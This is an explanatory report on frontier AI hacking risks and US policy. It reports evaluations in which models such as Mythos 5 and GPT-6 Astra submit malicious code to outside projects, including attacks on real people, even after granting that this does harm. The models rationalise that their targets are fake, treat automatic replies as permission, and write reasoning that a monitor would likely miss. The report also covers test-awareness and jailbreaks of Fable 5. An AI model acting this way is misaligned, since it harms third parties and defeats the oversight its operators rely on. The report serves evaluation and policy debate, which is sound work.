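In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation with no internet connection. A model can only hold so much text at once, so on a long task it regularly replaces its full history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, and added facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person or that the internet was real. They then either let the model carry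 on or asked it directly about the maintainer and the rules.

After about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and break the rules. But when the researchers let it continue the task, it attacked in every sample they observed, even with 16 additions. When they also added a section instructing it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

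The model's arguments were also poor. For example, it found a file in the project with instructions for an AI coding assistant and concluded that the maintainer must be an AI, though many human programmers keep such a file. The researchers listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument, and every such argument they found supported the view that the target was fake. Mythos 5 used these arguments more often than any other model in the comparison, including less capable ones, so a lack of ability does not explain them. The researchers call this motivated reasoning because the model seems to settle on whatever conclusion lets it finish the task.

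This is good evidence against an honest mistake, but it doesn't explain why the model behaves this way. The researchers suspect its training rewarded finishing tasks too strongly. They could not check this without details of the training, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour. The finding also raises a problem for monitoring. In one of Anthropic's own incidents, the model's written reasoning made the attack look legitimate, so the company's monitor would probably have missed it.

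Other models had the same problem. Six of the seven models in the replay, all except Claude Opus 5.5, often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on how the question is worded. When the models were asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three still showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

### Testing for the same behaviour before a release

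After the incident, UK AISI built a test to see whether other models would do the same thing, and used it on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal et al., 2026) describes the test's 100 scenarios, in which the model faces a hard hacking challenge, earlier attempts have failed, and the internet seems to be available. UK AISI ran each scenario five times. Another AI model simulated the response to each of GPT-6 Astra's actions, so none could reach a real computer. OpenAI provided full access to the chain of thought, and its hacking classifiers were off.

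GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29 percent of runs, compared with 6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Many runs stalled when the model could not create an account, so longer runs might have produced higher figures.

The researchers also looked more closely at the ten scenarios that had caused the most trouble. In 82 percent of those runs, GPT-6 Astra asked the operator for permission to do something specific. It always received an automatic reply to use its best judgement, and in 44 percent of runs it treated this as approval. When the researchers added one line to the instructions, stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Customers can add the same line, but 4 attacks in 49 runs is still far too many for an agent with access to a real network.

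It is harder to say whether the test changed the model. Souly and colleagues expected OpenAI's classifiers to block much of this behaviour in the released product, but they were not a response to the test. A month later, Järviniemi and colleagues reported a rate of 32 percent for the same model. That suggests OpenAI had not trained the behaviour out of GPT-6 Astra, unless both figures come from the version it supplied before release.

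The later study compared eight models. Mythos 5 was the worst, attempting deliveries in 60 percent of runs. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 8 percent, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 percent and Claude Opus 5 in 1 percent, while Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 almost never did. A low rate was not always reassuring, because when GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 held back, their reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles. A more capable model with the same attitude might have gone ahead.

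### Why a good result may not mean a safe model

A model may notice that it is in a test, which can make it look more or less dangerous than it is. If it concludes that the people and computers are fake, it may attack because it expects no one to get hurt. In 89 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that its surroundings were fabricated, so its high attack rate may overstate the danger. If a model instead suspects that someone is testing its conduct, it may behave better than it otherwise would. Mythos 5 voiced this suspicion in only 2 percent of runs, but the newer Claude models voiced it much more often.

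This makes Anthropic's progress hard to judge. The company found that its newer models began the same attack far less often in its own replays. UK AISI also measured a large improvement but would not attribute it to better alignment, because the models might just have become better at spotting tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes this as a disagreement between Anthropic and UK AISI. UK AISI's caution seems justified, because its two experiments gave different results. Mythos 5.1 almost never attacked in the new scenarios, but it often did in the replay of the July incident, where the attack was already under way. Better training may have made newer models less likely to start an attack without making them much more likely to abandon one.

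More realistic tests would help, but they can put outsiders at risk. The July exercise was realistic because the agents had access to the real internet, which also let them reach real people. A sealed simulation protects outsiders but gives the model more clues that its environment isn't real. UK AISI is trying to make its simulations more convincing, and will have to keep doing so as models get better at detecting errors in them.

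Lack of time is also a problem. The testers of GPT-6 Astra had to write scenarios, correct mistakes in the simulation and check the automatic grading by hand, and the hacking ranges need many long attempts. A short testing period or a late start leaves little time for this work. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that UK AISI regained access only after 17 days.

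Even an early and thorough test before release may come too late for some risks. Developers use new models internally before selling them, and an agent working inside a company can reach the internet without a public launch. UK AISI warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development. It wants to develop better practices for that stage with developers but is not seeking to make them compulsory.

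## How does the US review models that are good at hacking, and who gets them first?

CAISI's testing agreements cover several kinds of danger, and the developer decides which models to share. Since June 2026, the United States has had a separate review for models that are unusually good at hacking. President Trump created it in section 3 of Executive Order 14409. An intelligence agency decides which models qualify for this review, and officials help choose who may use them before the public can.

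### From Project Glasswing to an executive order

Before the order, Anthropic chose its own early users. In April 2026, it announced that Claude Mythos Preview could break into major operating systems and applications on its own. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it shared the model with about 50 organisations so that they could find and patch flaws in their software before criminals got similar models.

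Anthropic then planned to add another 70 organisations, but the White House objected. Officials cited national security. They also questioned whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government, which gave the government its own reason to keep the list short.

By May, officials were drafting an order that would give them a formal role. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI executive order seeks early government access to advanced models* (2026) reported that the draft had one part on cybersecurity and another on "covered frontier models", and that the administration could not agree on how far to go. On 19 May the Office of the National Cyber Director briefed companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Reflection AI. Trump might sign within two days, according to Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026), which cited The Information.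 Instead he pulled the draft back on 21 May, as an opinion article in American Courant recounts.

Trump signed a reduced version of the order on 2 June. It allowed the government up to 30 days of access before a model's release, down from 90 in the draft. The cut mattered to companies that release a new model every few months, because a 90-day wait could have taken up most of the time between releases.

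### What section 3 provides

Section 3, as printed in the Federal Register, gave officials 60 days to produce a classified test of hacking ability and a voluntary framework for reviewing the models that do well on it.

The Treasury, the Defense Department (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through CISA) were to develop the test together and set a threshold, the level of hacking ability at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA director then makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. This wording clearly puts the director in charge of designating models, but it may also give the director the final say on the threshold.

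The framework lets a developer ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can let the government use it for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer can also work with officials to select those partners, who get the model early to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The word "other" suggests that the government is also a trusted partner, and the first to get access.

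The government's access comes with conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats, intellectual property, use and disclosure. Section 3 has no matching conditions for the other partners. If an employee of a partner bank wanted to use the model to attack a competitor, the order would offer no protection beyond ordinary criminal law. Unless the framework adds protections, the developer would have to rely on its contract with the bank and its own monitoring.

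Under a final clause, section 3 cannot be read to authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so a developer can decline the review. Just Security, a law and policy publication, argued that Trump could not lawfully have created such a requirement anyway without an existing statute or a new law from Congress. Critics doubt that a developer would dare to decline, since the administration forced Anthropic to suspend two models ten days after the order and soon afterwards asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the scheme "voluntary" in name only. Adam Thierer of the right-leaning R Street Institute also called it de facto licensing in comments to Semafor.

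The Congressional Research Service noted that the order relies on existing budgets and leaves unclear who would do technical work such as building the test. The service also said the review could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, its criteria are too narrow, or it is too short to find the risks.

### What 30 days does to a launch date

The 30 days run before the release to trusted partners, who then have a period of early access before the public launch.

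Suppose a developer has nearly finished a model called Heron in early 2027. Officials take two weeks to decide that Heron is covered and then use their full 30 days. The partners get six weeks to look for flaws in their systems.

| Date | What happens | What the order fixes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The developer asks whether Heron is covered | No deadline for an answer |
| 15 March | The NSA director designates Heron, and the government gets access | Up to 30 days |
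| 14 April | Trusted partners get access | No minimum or maximum period |
| 26 May | The public gets access | No date |

If the 30 days ran up to the public launch, Heron could go on sale on 14 April. Under the order's sequence, it goes on sale six weeks later, 86 days after the developer first asked. The partner stage is the longest part of that wait, and the order doesn't set its length. A developer in a hurry could give partners a single day and launch on 15 April, while a bank with decades of old software might want the stage to last six months.

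The developer could save time by asking for a decision while it is still training the model. However, officials who briefed the industry in August encouraged companies to hand over models as close to public release as possible, according to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). This makes sense because scores for an early version may not hold for the finished one, as UK AISI found with Mythos Preview. But a late handover puts the whole review at the end of development, when the company has little time to fix problems and a delay hurts it most.

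### A finished framework that few people have seen

On 3 August a White House official said that the framework had been complete by the 1 August deadline. Axios reported in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had given feedback on a draft. On 4 August Semafor reported that those three companies and Meta had yet to see details. Both accounts could be right if the draft left out much of the final text, but neither outlet explained the difference.

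Officials presented the finished framework to invited companies on 4 August. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI attended, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) in the Daily Signal. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips AI companies use, also sent staff, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The companies could not scan or photograph the document. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that a month later they were essentially working from memory.

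Outsiders know the framework's contents only through people at such meetings, who told Axios that it defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. A closed model is one whose developer keeps its weights private. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees can use it and detailed logs of who does. Officials from several parts of the administration take part.

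This definition doesn't quite match the order, which is about hacking ability alone and does not exclude models with published weights. It also gives developers little guidance. In September, people familiar with the process told Axios that companies still didn't know how to approach the government, who would review their models or how to tell whether a model was covered. One of these people described the definition as the government telling industry "you know what I mean".

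Excluding Chinese open models makes more sense than excluding American ones. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that a voluntary scheme was never going to work for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. But an American developer could show officials an open model before publishing the weights, which is the only time a review could keep the model from people who would misuse it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, warned in the same article that the exemption could also help Chinese open-source companies. Officials may have seen the problem. Mitchell reported that they told the companies on 4 August that they were considering extending the scheme to open models.

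The White House does not plan to publish the framework, though Semafor reported that officials told companies they would hold a public event to promote it. On 1 September the non-profit group Protect Democracy sued for the framework's release. The group had filed a Freedom of Information Act request in August for the text, its legal basis and the names of participating companies, but had received no records three weeks later. In its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), the group argued that the framework appears to be unclassified, since officials had already shown it to private companies.

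Eight days later, 28 organisations wrote to Trump asking for the framework to be published. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the coalition, which ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen. CBS News reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported the same on 13 October.

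### The review of GPT-6 Astra

Since finishing the framework, the administration has reviewed at least one model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Sam Altman confirmed the review in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). He said it was voluntary, "but we of course did it," and called it a "productive process".

Altman did not say in the interview whether the NSA director had designated Astra a covered frontier model, but the designation seems likely given how well the model can hack. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level. With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The overview does not discuss the government's review, including what officials found or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result.

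OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, so a full 30-day review would have had to begin by 4 August, the day officials briefed the industry. Either the review was shorter than 30 days or it started before companies had seen the final rules. The second explanation fits Semafor's report that the framework was likely to mirror evaluations already under way.

Astra also shows how short the partner stage can be. OpenAI gave it first to a limited set of organisations in the Daybreak Access programme and promised it to paying customers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A few days are enough to scan some important code, but rarely enough to confirm any flaws found, write patches and install them across a large company.

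OpenAI had another way to give defenders an advantage. It said it would reserve Astra's most powerful hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers, even after launch. In principle, this advantage lasts much longer than a head start of a few days, but it depends on safeguards that stop everyone else from using those abilities, and a good jailbreak could get past them. Anthropic's approach with Mythos Preview was safer in this respect because criminals without access to the model couldn't jailbreak it, but it also kept the model from many legitimate users.

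Section 3 does not require partners to report how many flaws they find or fix, so the public depends on companies and their partners to volunteer the figures. The number fixed matters more than the number found. If a partner finds 500 flaws and patches 50, attackers with a similar model can still exploit the other 450.

### Who is left out

When Protect Democracy sued in September, neither the names of any trusted partners nor the criteria for choosing them were public. The order's purpose suggests that large operators of critical infrastructure would come first, but the outlook for smaller ones is less clear. Section 2 of the order offers rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities access only "where appropriate", and it doesn't oblige any developer to accept them as partners.

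A small water company might not gain much from direct access to a model. It may have one person looking after its computers, and only the companies that wrote its software can repair it. A model could help that person find weak passwords or machines exposed to the internet by mistake. For flaws in the software itself, the supplier's access to the model and how quickly it sends out patches matter more.

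Open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, are in a more awkward position. They maintain freely available code used in much of the world's commercial software, but the order does not mention them. A large partner can use a frontier model to scan their code and send them hundreds of reports. Maintainers without access to the model then have to work out by hand which flaws are real and repair them.

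Axios reported that it was also unclear in August whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner. The European Union declined to comment and Britain did not respond. Foreign hospitals often run the same software as American ones, so they benefit when an American partner finds a flaw and the supplier issues a patch. But attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed, so anyone who hears about the patch late is in more danger than before it was issued. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, treats the order as part of a wider shift that takes the question of who may use these models out of open politics.

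Smaller AI developers have a different complaint: they could be subject to the review without knowing its rules. Officials generally left small and open-source companies out of their discussions, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). People in the industry told Semafor that companies that haven't seen the framework may not volunteer because they don't know what they would be agreeing to. The government would then lose information about the developers it knows least about.

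### How much needs to be secret?

The White House has a good case for keeping the test itself secret. If the tasks were public, a developer could train its model to score just below the threshold. Foreign intelligence services could study the tasks to learn which kinds of attack worry the NSA and which it may not know about. Some tasks may draw on classified methods or on flaws that nobody has fixed.

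Whether to publish the threshold is less clear. Attackers would learn very little from a rule such as "a model is covered if it can take over a company network without help", since UK AISI has already published results of that kind. A precise score would be more useful to them if they could also get the test. Publishing the names of partners is risky too, because anyone trying to steal a powerful model would know which companies to break into.

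None of this explains why the rest has to be secret. A description of how to submit a model, which office decides, how long it takes and what happens to the company's data would not help anyone attack a hospital. The order classifies only the benchmarking process, and *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the framework is unclassified. Asked about this, a White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Many unclassified government documents are not broadcast to everyone, but that is not a reason to withhold this one.

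The request in the coalition's letter is hard to argue against because it is so limited. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the other signatories want the framework's standards, requirements, structure and working details released, but accept that officials may withhold some portions for confidentiality or national security. Chris McGuire, who studies China and new technologies at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the decision to withhold the framework "baffling" in Fortune (2026).

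The letter also argues that secrecy favours large companies and could let them shape the rules to suit themselves. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) makes much the same argument. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on the draft, so they can plan a launch around rules that a smaller rival has never seen. The rival couldn't tell an investor how long the government could hold up its next model.

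This advantage may be modest for now. Sources told Axios that many companies with less advanced systems will probably fall outside the framework. Those companies don't need a review, so they lose nothing by missing one. The large companies also bear most of the delay. The problem is greatest for a small developer whose next model might barely pass the threshold, and the number of such developers will grow as hacking ability spreads to cheaper models.

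An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that officials keep the hacking tests classified but publish a simple screen, based on computing power or general capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review. Officials could update the screen as models improve. It would catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones, since a small model trained specially for hacking might use little computing power. It would still help developers, who now have to guess whether their models will be reviewed.

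### One agency, two jobs

The Federation of American Scientists, a research group that advises on science policy, published Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. If the test misses a dangerous model, no review takes place. If it wrongly flags a harmless one, the developer faces weeks of delay and cannot see the score it would need to dispute.

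The order spreads the work more widely than this suggests, because three departments develop the test and the director has to consult several officials. But they all work for the president, and none of them can veto a designation. The NSA is also the best qualified for the job, since few organisations know as much about breaking into computers.

That expertise creates a conflict of interest that Liu's proposal does not address. The NSA defends American systems, but it also spies on foreign ones, and an unknown software flaw is valuable for spying only until someone fixes it. Under section 3, the government can use a covered model for up to 30 days before any bank or power company gets it. Officials could spend that time finding flaws to repair or to exploit. The framework is supposed to set conditions on how the government uses the models, which is another reason to publish at least that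 part. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill on frontier AI, told Fortune that oversight belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned".

Liu's first proposal is to bring in assessors from federally funded research and development centres. These are non-profit laboratories that work mainly for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They have secure buildings, cleared staff and experience with both AI and hacking. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the companies whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the programme for approving cloud services for government use.

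The centres would provide a second opinion from people who are allowed to see the classified material. The Federation of American Scientists concedes that this would take extra time and resources, but considers it manageable because the centres already work for the Defense Department. That relationship also limits their independence, because the NSA is part of the department and a centre that regularly contradicted the NSA director would be contradicting its main customer. The centres are therefore better placed to catch technical errors than to resist political pressure.

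Liu also wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. For example, officials might admit any company that runs a regional power grid or maintains software used in most hospitals, if it can keep the model secure. An organisation could then check whether it qualifies and complain if officials rejected it but accepted a similar one.

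Publishing the criteria for choosing partners would do more than the first proposal to prevent favouritism. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that secretly makes the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refuses the Democratic one. It offers no evidence that this has happened, but without public criteria or a list of partners, outsiders would struggle to find out if it did. Attackers would also learn very little from the criteria, since they can already guess that power grids and hospitals need protection. NIST could publish the criteria while the NSA kept its test, its threshold and even the partners' names secret.

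## Can a government halt a model's release?

The 30-day review is voluntary, and Congress has not passed a law that lets officials block an AI model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department instead used export law, which normally governs what American companies may send abroad, against two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off worldwide within hours, and the department took 18 days to lift its order completely.

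### Four days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5, which has hacking classifiers, went on general sale, while Mythos 5 went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners.

Before the launch, the US government, UK AISI and private testers had helped Anthropic attack Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None had found a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and heard no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

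Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, also tested Fable 5. Its researchers found a way past the safeguards and told Anthropic. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on Thursday 11 June during a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. A person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Cai and Haslett (2026), in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, that the administration had asked the company for feedback. Axios reported that at least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning.

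On Friday morning senior officials met to discuss the model. They had run Amazon's findings past the NSA and felt they had "proof", a White House official told Cai and Haslett. At about 1 p.m., according to Anthropic's side, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat it did not describe. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a series of calls that the bypass was narrow, but he did not persuade the officials. At 5:21 p.m. the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Lutnick, and by about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

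Lutnick had required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). That included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. He had not banned the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it blocked everyone from using them, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

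### What the two sides dispute

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). A senior official blamed the export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" (FOX Business, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Several of the outlet's sources said the government had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test case for Trump's executive order. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company never refused to fix anything and that the first call included a deadline but no details.

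Each account could be partly true. A demand to withdraw a model within 90 minutes leaves little time to fix it, particularly if nobody explains the problem. But Amodei could have paused access for a day while his engineers investigated the report, and he seems to have spent the calls arguing that the finding was minor.

The technical disagreement is more important. Officials told FOX Business that the workaround opened up the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic disputed this in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), writing that the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic tested other models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 were among those that could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could write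 the same exploit demonstration.

If these results are right, the jailbreak gave attackers only what they could already get elsewhere. But Anthropic had a great deal of money at stake, and its first statement mentioned only minor, previously known vulnerabilities and did not mention the exploit code. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with what the researchers had found, and that defenders need AI models to do this kind of work. She supports Anthropic's account of what the report contained, though Anthropic had chosen to share the report with her.

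The government has publicly disclosed much less. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which handles export controls within the Commerce Department. He told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When members asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). The evaluation does not appear to be public.

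Officials may also have had reasons for the order that predated Amazon's report. Herrera and Nolan, citing the *Washington Post*, describe a dispute over who could use Mythos. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. The NSA was reportedly pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 was released. If so, Amazon's report may explain the order's timing better than its motive.

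Semafor also reported a suspicion that a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had, and Nolan notes that, according to Anthropic, the White House never raised Chinese access in their conversations. Some critics suspected the government was taking revenge for Anthropic's earlier quarrel with the Pentagon, but Sacks denied any connection.

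### How far export law reaches

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell an individual company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department has often sent such letters to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. It had never before used one to control access to an AI model.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export regulation also lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. Lutnick cited that risk and threatened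 "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

The regulation is an awkward basis for an order that also covered Canadians and Britons. A more basic problem is that Anthropic may not be exporting anything when a foreigner asks Fable 5 a question. Under American law, a company that reveals controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States has made a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Handing over model weights would probably count, but a customer sees only the model's answers.

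The Commerce Department had long taken the position that using software remotely is not an export. Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that companies have relied on since. Congress was also considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which would hardly be necessary if the department already had that power.

The department could answer that access to a model leaks some of the technology. A rival can send the model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument unconvincing because, under the regulations, a company can give a foreigner in the United States an ordinary program's executable code without making a deemed export, even though a patient engineer could reconstruct some of the source code from it.

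No judge has ruled on any of this. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the department's authority. It dropped the case after access was restored, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. In November the department issued a new rule on remote access, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes it as covering chips and servers and does not mention models.

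Even if the order was lawful, it had two practical limits. It applied only to foreigners, but Americans also lost access because Anthropic couldn't tell the two groups apart. A developer that checked passports could have kept serving its American customers. The order also worked only because Anthropic keeps its weights private.

### Critics of the order, and of Anthropic

On Sunday 14 June, more than a hundred cybersecurity and technology executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the government to lift the order. They wrote that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" without a real risk to justify it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, told Bloomberg Government that the order shortened the limited time defenders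 have to prepare before attackers make full use of frontier AI.

Others thought Anthropic was to blame. It had called Mythos too dangerous to release widely, and two months later it was selling a model built on the same technology with the assurance that its safeguards would hold. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus: "They wrote the legal predicate themselves and called it a brand." Girnus is right that a company that advertises a danger should not be surprised when officials believe it. But Anthropic's warnings were about Mythos without safeguards, and they don't show whether this jailbreak gave anyone access to Mythos's dangerous abilities.

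On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House objected to the order in 12 questions sent to Lutnick (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked for the technical evidence behind the order and whether the department had held other models, including those with published weights, to the same standard. They also asked whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem before the order, and what it would have to do to get the controls lifted.

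At the July hearing, Kessler confirmed that the order had not gone through interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but he said an "is informed" letter does not need their approval. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was making policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", S&P Global reported.

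### How the models came back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington within days. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies could then use the model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but came back first, which made sense because officials could vet its small group of users. Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

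By then Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99 percent of cases. That figure covers one technique, so it doesn't measure how well Fable 5 resists others. The classifier also raises more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. When it blocks a request, the user gets an answer from Opus 4.8 instead.

In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities. If those tests were sound, the new classifier probably does little to stop attackers, while programmers get answers from a weaker model every day because of it. Anthropic more or less concedes this, since it maintains that the technique exposed only routine defensive work. The classifier's main use may have been to give the government a concrete fix to cite.

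Anthropic also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is a company's summary of a government finding, so we should treat it with some care. If it is accurate, the government's own testers saw strength in the safeguards that Lutnick had considered too risky to leave in place. Strong safeguards can still have a serious flaw, but someone has to judge how serious it is.

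Lutnick attached conditions to the settlement. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Frenkel and Swanson reported that the department "reserves the right to reevaluate" its decision if Anthropic breaks its commitments or circumstances change. The law firm Spencer Fane objects in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Lutnick gave no criteria for bringing the controls back and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Spencer Fane represented Legion LegalTech, but its objection is fair, because almost anything could count as a change in circumstances.

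Anthropic published four commitments of its own:

- **Early access.** When a model significantly advances abilities relevant to national security, designated agencies will get expanded early access to it and its safeguards, and Anthropic staff will help them with the tests.
- **Information.** The company will quickly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share its threat reports before publication, and join the clearinghouse for software flaws that Trump's order set up.
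- **Research.** It will provide dedicated teams and computing power for joint work with the government.
- **A common standard.** It will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary standard for security and testing.

These promises are more detailed than Lutnick's conditions. The first also goes beyond what NIST announced about Anthropic's original testing agreement, because it covers the safeguards and adds company staff. But Anthropic did not say how many days of early access or how much computing power it would give.

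### Measuring the severity of a jailbreak

Much of the argument in June was about how serious the jailbreak was, which the two sides had no agreed way to measure. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, although many experts told Herrera and Nolan that every current model is vulnerable to some form of jailbreak. A government that withdraws models over any jailbreak would have to withdraw every current model. But if developers alone decide which jailbreaks matter, officials have to trust companies that lose money whenever a model goes offline.

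Soon after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, a common measure it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It has five levels: 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) and 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes.

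| Axis | What it measures | Scores low | Scores high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other available tools can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works for | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and skill with AI it takes to turn the technique into an attack | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second attempt |
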